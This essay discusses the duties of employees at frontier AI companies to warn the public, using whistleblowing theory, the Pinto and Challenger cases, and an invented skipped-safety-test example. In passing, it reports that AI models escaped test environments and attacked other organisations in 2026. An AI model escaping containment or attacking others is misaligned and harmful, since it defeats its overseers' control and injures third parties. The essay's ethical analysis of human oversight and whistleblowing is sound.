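# Duties of AI employees to warn the public and refuse dangerous work

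## What an employee who thinks the lab is reckless can do

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and are known in the field as frontier AI companies. Some of their staff believe that this work could end in disaster and that their employer is not taking enough care. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies worry about unreleased models. An employee with that worry knows things that voters and regulators do not. She has also signed contracts, earns a great deal of money, and may think that the company behaves better with her in it. What she owes the public is mostly a question of ethics and partly one of law.

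Philosophers usually discuss this employee's options as whistleblowing, in which a current or former insider discloses non-public information about serious danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. Many definitions are narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five usual elements: an insider, non-public information, illegal or immoral activity, a route outside the normal chain of command, and the aim of solving the problem. Its example is an employee who finds that her firm bribes officials and tells a journalist. AI employees often do something that lacks one of these elements. For example, a researcher who tells a newspaper that her company is moving too fast may reveal no non-public information.

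### From a word with the manager to a public resignation

The mildest step is to raise the concern through an internal channel, which is any route within the company, from a manager or hotline up to the board. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lets staff go to their manager, the legal and compliance teams, or a line that takes anonymous reports. For suspected misconduct, such as a breach of law or company policy, investigators gather documents and interview people, and the employee should normally get an update within 30 days. For an "AI safety concern", compliance staff check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, but there is no formal investigation. They may pass the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's reason for the difference is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. That is reasonable, but it means an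 employee can use the channel correctly and learn only that someone senior has already made the decision.

An employee who speaks up internally reveals nothing to outsiders and can drop the matter later. Her manager may still hold it against her, and she will be the first suspect if the same facts reach a newspaper. She also loses time. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule.

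An employee can also refuse an assignment on moral grounds and try to keep her job. Her manager and probably her team will know she objects, but outsiders won't. She can later change her mind and take up the work, though a colleague may have finished it by then. The main risk is dismissal. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can fire them for almost any reason. Protection for people who refuse is narrow. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a rule against punishing someone who refuses to help break the law, and OpenAI promises not to punish employees for refusing to take part in misconduct. Neither clearly protects an engineer who refuses lawful work because she thinks it is reckless.

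An employee who reports to a regulator shares the facts outside the company, but with a small audience. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company, and it names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. Once officials have the information, the employee cannot take it back, and they may open an inquiry even if she no longer wants one. She also risks retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern, if the company works out who reported it. Many people hold back because they believe no one will act on a report. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) call this belief the primary deterrent to whistleblowing.

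A public warning tells everyone that a danger exists, with or without confidential facts. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, compares reports made internally, to supervisory authorities and to the public, and finds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. A newspaper story reaches rivals and criminals as well as voters, and nobody can take it back. OpenAI treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and Ganz and Koch describe legal protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States. A journalist at Transformer who has worked with many whistleblowers finds that they usually go to the press last, after raising the problem informally several times and trying the official channel without success.

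An employee can also resign. A quiet resignation reveals almost nothing, since people change jobs all the time. It ends her own part in the work, but she loses her salary, any unvested shares, and her view of what the company does next. She may be able to return, and she can still speak later, although what she knows will quickly go out of date. Resigning with a public statement brings the same losses and cannot be undone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic over its conduct and that of its rivals, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

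Employees don't have to take these steps in order, and they can combine some of them. For example, they can warn the public without resigning, or resign quietly and go to a regulator the next day.

### Permitted, required, or beyond duty

An employee is permitted to warn the public if she does no wrong by warning them, and required to if she does wrong by staying silent. The second claim is much stronger. Writers who call whistleblowing "justified" sometimes mean that it is permitted and sometimes that it is required.

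An act can also be supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern debate to a 1958 essay by J. O. Urmson. Philosophers had sorted acts into obligatory, permitted or indifferent, and prohibited. Urmson questioned these categories with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. The act is hardly indifferent, yet no one could have blamed him for not doing it. If warning the public is also supererogatory, the public may admire employees who speak up but can't fairly blame those who keep quiet. Boot raises this possibility because employers often demote, bully or dismiss whistleblowers, and some have gone to prison.

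A pro tanto duty has real weight, but other duties can outweigh it. Sophia, an online course provider, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's similar definition of a pro tanto reason, which "has genuine weight, but nonetheless may be outweighed by other considerations". The idea owes much to W. D. Ross, whose list of such duties includes keeping promises. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) explains that in Ross's theory each duty always has some weight, but none always overrides the others. For example, someone who breaks a lunch date to help at a car crash has acted rightly but still owes her friend an explanation.

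Many business ethicists believe that employees have a duty of loyalty to their firm, which other considerations can outweigh, and that whistleblowing therefore needs a justification. Others answer that a job is only an exchange of money for labour and creates no duty of loyalty. But even a purely commercial deal includes promises, and an AI employee has normally promised in writing to keep the firm's secrets, so whistleblowing may still need a justification.

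### The contracts

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, promises not to reveal the employer's non-public information. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI's agreements forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

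A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI once included such terms in its exit paperwork, with departing employees' equity at stake. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the terms would have silenced critics indefinitely. OpenAI apologised in 2024 and promised not to enforce them.

Vesting is how employees earn company shares, or rights to shares, in instalments. An employee owns her vested equity, but she normally loses unvested equity when she leaves. Using self-reported data, Ganz and Koch put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it, or very roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity.

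### How the AI case differs from a bribe

In the bribery example, the wrongdoing has already happened, it is illegal, nobody defends it, and the firm would deny it. Fears about advanced AI differ on all four points.

Most of the feared harm has not happened yet. The 2026 escapes hurt organisations, but they were far less serious than the catastrophe that worries people such as Coxon. An employee who waits for proof may get it too late, but acting sooner risks being wrong.

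The conduct is often legal, too. Employees who signed a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn" complained that many of the risks were "not yet regulated". Ganz and Koch describe the same gap in whistleblower statutes, which often protect reports of a broken law, when here there may be no law to break. A few US states also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee who worries that a model is too good at manipulating its users might have trouble qualifying for protection under either standard.

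Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Even if two people agree that the risk is 5 percent, one may think it reckless to continue while the other disagrees because they expect a less careful rival to build the same system anyway.

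The oddest difference is that people at AI companies publicly acknowledge the danger of their work, whereas managers at a firm that pays bribes keep the bribes secret. Hubinger gave his estimate in public while working at Anthropic. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-September chief executives of such companies were calling for a slowdown themselves.

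### Hidden facts and an insider's judgement

Even if the general danger is publicly known, an insider can still add facts that outsiders lack, or her own judgement of what the facts amount to. The facts are things that others could check if they had access, such as a test result, an email or a skipped procedure. A judgement is a conclusion she draws, for instance that the company is careless or the risk too high. Coxon's verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly", is a judgement. The story of the two ignored OpenAI employees consists of facts, namely that they warned executives months before the escapes and that the executives pressed on.

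Facts can persuade people who have no reason to trust the speaker. But revealing them will often break a confidentiality agreement, and it may create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as the details of a weakness in a model's safeguards. Sharing only a judgement usually reveals no company secrets, though it may break a non-disparagement agreement. Outsiders cannot easily test a judgement, so how much it persuades them depends heavily on who gives it, and a sincere employee who knows one team well may be wrong about the company as a whole. Under the five-element definition, sharing only a judgement is not whistleblowing, because it does not include non-public information.

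Opinion and fact are sometimes hard to tell apart. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is a factual report of what people inside the industry think, though it reads like opinion, and outsiders had no good way to find it out.

### The skipped-test example

An invented case helps compare the rival views of what employees owe. An engineer at a frontier AI company in California maintains the software that runs safety tests on new models and gathers the results for the company's release reports. The company has publicly promised to test, before every major release, whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Three weeks ago it released a new model.

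The employee has seen the test log, which shows that an early version of the model passed but has no run on the version released after two more months of training. She has also seen a message in which a release manager wrote that the test would take nine days and could be done after launch. The public release report lists the test without saying which version the staff tested.

The rest is inference. She believes executives approved the omission and did it to keep the launch date. She suspects the final version is more dangerous than the early one, but she has no test result to prove it. Another team may have run the test on a system she cannot see, or the company's safety committee may have granted an exception for a decent reason.

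She told her manager, who said that leadership had made the decision. She then filed a report through the company's anonymous line and has received only an acknowledgement. She has not approached the board, a regulator or a journalist. She does not know whether the launch process had a gap or someone intentionally breached safety policy. If her company's rules resemble OpenAI's, the company would review the first as a safety concern and investigate the second as misconduct.

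About half her pay is in shares, and about $560,000 worth will vest over the next two years if she stays. She has signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-disparagement agreement, which the company may ask her to sign when she leaves. Her US work visa depends on her employer. If the company dismisses her, she must quickly find another sponsor or leave the country, and Ganz and Koch warn that losing a visa can make it hard to bring a retaliation claim.

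## The view that employees must warn when they can prevent serious harm

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, gave the best-known answer to this engineer's question. In his view, employees may warn the public about a dangerous product once they have tried to fix the problem internally. They have a duty to warn only if they can also prove the danger and have strong reason to think the warning will work. Both the permission and the duty rest on preventing serious harm. Philosophers call this the standard theory because it has long been the usual starting point. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* treats De George's conditions as the standard framework in business ethics.

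He wrote them for engineers and other workers in large corporations. In the passage that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he allows them to go public about a product's safety if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors do not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels within the company, including the board.

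For a moral obligation, he adds two more:

4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right about the situation and that the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

De George called this a rule of thumb, and his wording on permission is looser than many summaries suggest. He wrote that meeting the first three conditions is enough to make going public permissible, but not that going public is wrong if one of them is unmet. Conditions four and five, however, must both be met for there to be an obligation. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, strictly requires engineers to complete the internal steps before going outside their organization.

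De George begins with serious harm because a public accusation can hurt a company and everyone who works there, and a minor defect would not justify that. Conditions two and three make sense because managers may not know about the problem, or may have a good explanation, and they can usually change a product sooner than the public can force them to. Condition four protects companies from employees who are sincere but wrong.

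Without condition five, an employee might have to give up her career for nothing. NSPE's *Whistleblowing* points out that whistleblowing assumes that someone with authority will see why the disclosure matters and respond. Sometimes there is no such person. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* treats reporting that is risky and unlikely to work as beyond what duty requires, and warns that it can do more harm than good.

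### The Ford Pinto

De George worked out his conditions while writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could break it open. Ford had reason to expect this. The textbook chapter *1978* says that in 1968 the company had partly paid for a university study that recommended putting the tank above the axle. Ford then ran eleven crash tests before production, at an average of 31 miles per hour, according to a course text from PDHengineer. Only three cars kept their tanks intact, and all three had extra protection, which in one car was a plastic baffle that cost a dollar. Ford used none of these protections in the cars it sold.

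In 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. Later that year three teenagers died in a Pinto fire in Indiana, and the state prosecuted the company for reckless homicide. A jury acquitted it in 1980.

De George did not think the engineers who kept quiet had a duty to go public. He argued that engineers should test the car and tell managers what they find, but that it is not usually their role to set policy or decide how much risk is acceptable. He warned against a growing "myth of the engineer as moral hero". He was stricter with manufacturers, which he thought should never fall below the level of safety that current engineering makes possible.

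Ford's customers could not weigh safety against price because they did not know the results of its fuel tank tests. An engineer who published the results would have let buyers decide for themselves. De George was right that an engineer who understands fuel tanks has no special skill in weighing safety against price, but the engineer would have been claiming much less authority than someone setting Ford's policy.

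It is also unclear how many people at Ford realised they had a decision to make. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated the company's recalls, read field reports of Pintos catching fire. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, he writes that his conduct was legal and probably ethical by the standards of the time, but he doubts that it was moral. He questions the common assumption that people recognise a moral dilemma when they face one. Others at Ford saw the problem and kept quiet out of fear. *Defective Design Flaws, Ford Pinto, Ethics* reproduces a magazine exposé in which a Ford engineer says that the company would have fired anyone who raised the problem.

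### Rescue and the insider's knowledge

The standard theory starts from the principle that people ought to prevent grave harm to others when they can do so with moderate sacrifice. An employee can sometimes prevent such harm by warning the public, and few other people know enough to give the warning. So she ought to warn the public, unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* limits the principle to cases where helping requires little sacrifice.

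Most people accept that principle in cases of rescue. *Foundations of the duty to rescue* describes a 1908 lecture in which the legal scholar James Barr Ames imagined a man falling from a bridge while someone walks past a rope. Few people would defend walking on, but the law did not require the passer-by to throw the rope, and Ames found it hard to see why the law should stay that way.

McFarland (2012), in *Responsibility*, borrows four conditions for a duty to help from a 1972 book on ethical investing: someone's basic good or right is under threat, the helper is close to the problem, she can help without damage to herself or to her other important duties, and nobody else will help. Closeness here mostly means knowing about the problem. McFarland infers that the engineers who best understand a technology have a special duty to protect the public from it. Danley (1991), in *Ethics and the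 organizational person*, argues that engineers have no special duty, only the duties that any other employee in the same position would have. The two views differ less than they seem to, since both allow for a duty that comes from what a person is in a position to know.

Inside knowledge matters a great deal in AI. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing may suit the field because AI systems are hard to inspect and trade secrecy can block other routes to disclosure. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 percent of its cases the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many people count only insiders as whistleblowers. The skipped-test example better shows why inside knowledge matters. Outside researchers could test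 the released model, but they have little reason to hurry, because the company's report lists the test and only insiders can see that the log has a gap.

Warning the public is still much harder than throwing a rope to a drowning man. The passer-by can see that the man is drowning, risks nothing by helping, and does no damage if the man can in fact swim. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) examine how far the comparison holds in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, and conclude that a moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible but that the law could not sensibly enforce one. Lawmakers would have to specify who should know what, keep the whistleblower's risk low, and deal properly with people who raise mistaken concerns, and the paper argues that none of these conditions is met.

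All three problems are severe at a frontier AI company, where hundreds of people each know part of how a model was built and experts disagree about what the parts mean together. Legal duties can also backfire. Volokh (1999) argues in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* that laws punishing bystanders who fail to report a crime may discourage those who hesitated at first from coming forward later. A legal duty to warn could likewise discourage an AI employee who had kept quiet for a month from speaking up.

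None of this defeats the moral duty, but it raises the question of how much a rescuer can be required to sacrifice. The 1972 book excuses anyone who would suffer damage by helping. McFarland finds this too lenient. If a nuclear meltdown were nearly certain, he writes, an engineer ought to risk her job for a chance of preventing it. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) also doubts that the duty covers only rescues requiring very little sacrifice, and points to doctors' duties to warn. Bouville's *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007), however, observes that anyone could save more lives than a typical whistleblower by selling a house and giving the money to people who are starving. Almost nobody does, so he thinks it dishonest to demand ruinous sacrifices of employees. That is a good argument against a duty to help regardless of the sacrifice, but the standard theory needs only a duty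 to help when the sacrifice is moderate.

Rescue cases also mislead because, as *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics* argues, they treat emergencies as random events whose context does not matter. Companies under pressure to release will predictably be tempted to skip safety tests, and a regulator with access to the logs would catch more skipped tests than the occasional courageous employee would. McFarland likewise thinks changing institutions is more important than settling what a trapped individual should do. However, the engineer has to decide what to do before anyone makes those changes.

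### The five conditions in the skipped-test example

The missing test was for help with biological weapons, and a biological attack would easily count as serious harm. But De George wrote of harm that the product will do, and the engineer doesn't know that this model can do any. The early version passed that test, and the final version may be just as safe. She has found a failure to check for a danger, so condition one fails unless "harm" is read to include a serious risk of harm.

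She meets condition two, because she told her manager.

Her case fails condition three. She has used the anonymous line but has not approached the board. The model came out only three weeks ago, so an investigation may still be under way. The board could also do something useful quickly, since the test takes nine days. But the public can use the model while she waits.

From the log and the release manager's message, most reasonable people would conclude that the company probably launched the final version without the promised test. This evidence does not show that the model is dangerous, and it does not quite prove that the company's policy is wrong, because she cannot rule out an innocent explanation. She therefore fails condition four if she claims that "this model could help terrorists", but comes close to meeting it if she says only that the public report may be misleading.

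She clearly does not meet condition five. Publicity might well embarrass the company into running the test, but she has no strong evidence that this would prevent an attack, because there may be no attack to prevent.

On De George's account, she has no duty to go public. She also can't use his first three conditions to show that going public is permissible, but this doesn't mean it would be wrong. The obvious next step is to write to the board.

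### Delay, proof and the many hands

The harm may happen before an employee has tried every internal channel. The two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak security months before the models escaped, and another round of emails probably would not have changed much. Kenyon adds in *Repercussions and responsibility* that an internal report can give managers the chance to bury a concern and punish the person who raised it. Staff with little seniority or standing are most at risk of punishment. The engineer in the example, whose visa depends on her employer, has more to fear from writing to the board than a well-known senior scientist would.

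Defenders of the standard theory can accept most of this. Under TU Delft's version, employees need to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. EBSCO, citing the philosopher Robert Larmer, lets employees skip the internal route when the danger is immediate or when the employer could use the time to destroy evidence. These changes fit the original rule, which sent employees to managers first because managers could fix the problem fastest. That reason no longer applies when managers refuse to fix it or there is no time left.

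Conditions four and five are harder to defend, because together they could excuse almost everyone. Critics have disputed them for decades. James (1980), in *Whistleblowing*, defined the practice broadly enough to cover socially harmful activities as well as illegal ones, and he became one of De George's early opponents. Hoffman and Schwartz (2015), in *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, revisited the question in a commentary on De George's work. Michael Davis also rejects the standard theory partly because whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm.

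The evidence De George wants is rare. LLRX's *Why Don't More People Support Whistleblowers?*, an essay by a whistleblower, argues that managers will almost always deny wrongdoing, so an employee needs ironclad proof, which few can get. Many who raise a concern do not think of themselves as whistleblowers and never collect proof. It is even harder to get for someone like Coxon, who warned of human extinction, because no company document is likely to convince every reasonable, impartial expert of that risk. If De George is right, employees who fear the greatest harm will rarely have a duty to warn about it.

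Danley thinks that critics such as James misread De George. He finds a logical problem himself in De George's argument but defends its spirit, arguing that such questions seldom have neat necessary and sufficient conditions. Conditions four and five concern only when an employee is obligated to speak, so an employee without proof may still do so. Under De George's high standard, the public can't blame her if she stays silent, which seems fair when she has little more than a suspicion.

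Excusing an employee who lacks documents seems less fair when she could easily learn more. If only people with documents have a duty to warn, she can avoid the duty by never opening the file. The standard theory therefore needs an earlier duty to look into a serious suspicion, within reason. It should also require less evidence for a report to a regulator than for a newspaper story, because a regulator can demand the company's records and newspaper readers cannot.

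The number of employees creates another difficulty. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and each may think that someone else will speak or that one more voice would change nothing. McFarland describes how responsibility in institutions can be spread among so many people that nobody feels it, as when the Red Cross announces a blood shortage and everyone agrees that somebody ought to donate. Suppose that a joint warning by 500 employees would certainly stop a disaster, but a warning by any one of them would do nothing. Each employee, considered alone, then fails condition five, so the condition wrongly allows all 500 to stay silent.

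The natural reply is to apply the condition to the group. If the 500 have strong evidence that a joint warning would work, each has a duty to help organise it or at least join it. The textbook chapter on the Pinto *1978* asks students whether Ford's engineers could have banded together to postpone the car. AI employees are better placed to try, and their joint letter of July 2026 shows that they can organise across companies.

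### Lowering the probability of harm

A more general repair would be to have condition five require good reason to think that a warning lowers the probability of harm enough to justify its drawbacks, instead of strong evidence that the warning will prevent the harm.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the untested model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Suppose also that a public warning has a 60 percent chance of making the company run the test, and that running it would halve the risk, since staff would catch some weaknesses and miss others. The expected number of lives saved is

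0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 3.

The engineer's warning lowers the chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent. She has no duty to warn under De George's original wording, because there would almost certainly have been no attack even without her warning, but she may well have a duty under the revised wording. Her warning does more expected good than throwing the rope, which saves one man, but unlike the passer-by, she risks her job, her visa and a large sum in shares.

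By the same arithmetic, she should usually try the board first. Suppose the board has a 40 percent chance of ordering the test, and a public warning would still have a 60 percent chance of success if the board refused. Trying the board and then the public gives a 76 percent chance of getting the test done, compared with 60 percent for going straight to the public. It also gives her a 40 percent chance of not needing to go public. The advantage of trying the board first shrinks if the board takes months to answer.

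It also helps with the problem of numbers. If 30 employees had to speak together to save those three expected lives, each one's average share would be a tenth of a life, which is small but more than nothing. Each would also run less risk, because a company cannot easily dismiss 30 of its engineers at once.

But the inputs to this calculation are guesses. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the same warning saves 0.03 expected lives, and the engineer can't tell from the test log which figure is closer. The problem is much worse when employees fear extinction. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 80 expected lives, and almost any worried employee could persuade herself that her warning would do that much. A careless replacement for De George's condition, which excuses nearly everyone, would therefore oblige nearly everyone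 to warn.

A warning can also raise the probability of harm. News that nobody tested whether a model can help people make biological weapons is an information hazard, because it may attract people who want that help. If this raised the chance of an attack by 0.03 percentage points, it would cancel the whole benefit of the warning in the example. A false alarm might also lead the public to ignore the next warning.

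The revised condition is still better than the original, provided that the employee's estimate rests on evidence other people could check, that she subtracts the harm a warning may do, and that no less drastic step would work about as well. For the engineer, the less drastic step is to go to the board, and she should tell its members that the log has no test of the final version. If they refuse to act, or let the weeks pass without answering, she will have better evidence and no internal channel left to try. Whether she must then go public depends largely on how much she can fairly be asked to lose.

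## The view that employees must speak because they took part

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, bases the duty to speak on the employee's own part in the wrong. On this view, it matters that the engineer in the skipped-test example gathered the results for the release report that may now be misleading the public. It makes no difference under De George's conditions, which would apply equally to a colleague who came across the test log but had nothing to do with the report.

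### Burden, missing harm and failure

Davis thought the standard theory did not fit the known facts about whistleblowers. He found so many exceptions that they seemed to overwhelm the rule, and he sorted them into three paradoxes.

The standard theory requires people to prevent harm only when the sacrifice is moderate. Whistleblowers often lose far more than that, so the theory implies that hardly any real whistleblower had a duty to speak. This problem is called the paradox of burden. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after Tyler Shultz exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, its lawyers hounded him and his family, who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

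The paradox of missing harm arises when an employee exposes a wrong that doesn't put anyone in danger, such as a bribe or a falsified record. A defender of the standard theory could count a falsified record as a harm. Davis objects that "harm" would then mean little more than "moral wrong".

The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report. Some speak after the harm has happened, and others speak in time but can't get anyone to act. A duty that depends on strong evidence of success would apply to very few of them.

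### The six conditions of complicity theory

Under Davis's complicity theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for the public, when six conditions hold:

1. She learned it through her work for an organisation.
2. She belongs to that organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
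4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not publicly reveal what she knows.
5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

The first two conditions exclude a burglar who finds incriminating files and a conscript who never chose to serve. The word "legitimate" excludes a gang member who informs on the gang. Under condition six, an employee who has excellent evidence but turns out to be wrong never had a duty to speak, though few people would blame her for speaking.

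None of the conditions requires her to try internal channels first. But if the board would correct the wrong once she told it, her work would stop contributing to it, and condition four would not be met. So she still has a reason to go to the board when there is time.

Davis can now explain the heavy burden, because people must accept larger losses to avoid doing wrong themselves than to stop someone else from doing it. An accountant whose boss tells her to falsify the books must refuse even if she loses her job, but few people think she must give up her job to expose a fraud at another firm. Cases without harm are no longer a problem, since condition three requires only a serious wrong. Failure to stop the wrong is not a problem either, because the employee speaks to end her own part in it, and she may manage that even if the company carries on.

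### Boisjoly's testimony

Davis tests the theory on what Roger Boisjoly did after the space shuttle Challenger accident, which killed all seven crew members in January 1986. Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, and had argued against the launch. When a presidential commission investigated the accident, Thiokol's lawyers advised its witnesses to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Boisjoly ignored this advice and handed a member of the commission a packet of memos and activity reports. His testimony indicated that senior managers at Thiokol and NASA had known about problems with the seals in the rockets' joints.

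Boisjoly seems to have suffered for it. According to *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, he told the commission that Thiokol had sidelined him. His colleague McDonald, who also testified, had been in charge of the solid rocket motor project and many of its staff, and moved to a job in which he shared a staff with others. Thiokol called this a reorganisation, but the commission's chairman concluded that the company had punished both men.

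The testimony could no longer save the crew, so on Davis's reading the standard theory cannot explain why Boisjoly had to give it, but the complicity theory can. Boisjoly knew about the seals from his work, he worked at Thiokol by choice, and he had good reason to think the company was keeping the truth from the commission. He was also Thiokol's expert on the seals. If he had answered only yes or no, his expertise would have helped the company hide what it knew.

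This case suits the theory unusually well because the wrong was a cover-up, which depends on silence. A witness who speaks fully has stopped taking part in it. Most work on a dangerous product is different. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company writes training code for a model that she thinks it is reckless to build. If she warns the public and the company keeps using her code, she is still contributing. Davis allows for this in condition four, where he writes that her work will contribute "if (but not only if)" she keeps quiet. But if speaking doesn't end her part in the wrong, she has a stronger reason to refuse the work than to warn anyone about it. The complicity theory therefore makes a better case for exposing a hidden deception than for warning that a whole company is moving too fast.

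### Kline's defence of the standard theory

Kline (2006) replies in *On complicity theory* that the three paradoxes come from misunderstanding the standard theory or misreading its model cases, such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto.

De George's followers have a good answer to the paradox of burden. De George never said that most whistleblowers had a duty to speak, so his followers can accept that many whistleblowers did more than they had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one instance of a general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for others.

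Davis's Challenger example also faces a good objection. Boisjoly testified too late to save the Challenger crew, but NASA's other shuttles flew with the same kind of booster, and an honest account of the seals might have protected their crews. Because those crews were still at risk, Davis would need a different case to show that whistleblowers must sometimes speak when nobody is in danger.

Such cases are easy to find, however. Suppose a company lies about having tested a model that happens to be safe. The employee who wrote the lie surely ought to correct it, but the standard theory gives her no duty to do so.

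Davis's point about failure holds for De George's original wording but would not hold for the revised fifth condition, which requires only a good enough chance of lowering the risk. That revision changes the standard theory, though, so Davis can hardly have misread De George by overlooking it.

Kline's main objection is that the complicity theory cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, destroy jobs and lower its share price. Presumably the public accepts this damage because it wants protection from worse harm, and cares little whether employees are complicit. This is probably true, but it doesn't refute Davis, because the reason the law protects an act can differ from the reason a person must do it. For example, courts protect witnesses because they need accurate evidence, but a witness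 ought not to lie even when the lie wouldn't change the verdict. Likewise, an employee can have a duty to end her part in a wrong while the law protects her for the sake of public safety.

### Speaking up as part of the job

Davis and De George both treat whistleblowing as something an individual does when the organisation has failed. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that such an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They argue that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of the practices by which an organisation answers to the public for its conduct.

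As Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, this view treats an organisation as a system of connected roles that works only if people do what their roles require. Someone who abuses a role therefore threatens the whole organisation, and a colleague who reports the abuse helps the organisation correct itself. An internal investigator who reports corruption, for example, is doing her job. In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, Bocchiola and Ceva extend this reasoning to officeholders generally, who they say share a responsibility to examine and correct their institution's conduct.

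If reporting is routine, an employee doesn't have to be unusually brave or wait until the danger is extreme. Santoro thinks that making reporting routine goes too far and would keep whistleblowing as a last resort (*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, 2024). He also points out that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to oppose a wrong and in how much they contributed to it, so they should not all carry the same responsibility. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) is partly compatible with his first point, since it suggests using the last-resort view and the duty-of-office view together.

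Jing raises the more basic objection that the view relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. Secretive organisations such as intelligence agencies may commit wrongs systematically, and nobody can expect them to correct themselves when an employee files a report. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020) reviews Ceva and Bocchiola's book alongside Kate Kenny's study of international finance, where people have found it very hard to blow the whistle and bring about real change.

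Ceva and Bocchiola can reply that nobody would need to report wrongdoing in a perfect organisation. They are right, but who is responsible for the wrongdoing matters a lot. If one manager is hiding a problem, a report to the executives may well fix it. If the executives approved the wrongdoing, the employee is reporting it to the people responsible. A duty of office can then require her to go to the board or a regulator, but she can no longer treat the report as an ordinary part of her job. She may also be punished, as Boisjoly apparently was.

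Frontier AI companies seem to fall between these extremes. They have hotlines, safety committees and published commitments, so an employee can reasonably try to resolve concerns internally. But they keep a great deal secret, and their leaders often make the decisions that worry the staff.

### What the engineer owes on each view

The engineer had no duty to go public under De George's conditions, largely because she could not show that the model was dangerous. The complicity theory doesn't require her to show that. The wrong is that the company promised a test, apparently didn't run it on the version it released, and published a report that lets readers assume it did. She learned this through her work. She also gathered the results for the report, so her work helps to mislead people for as long as the report stays up.

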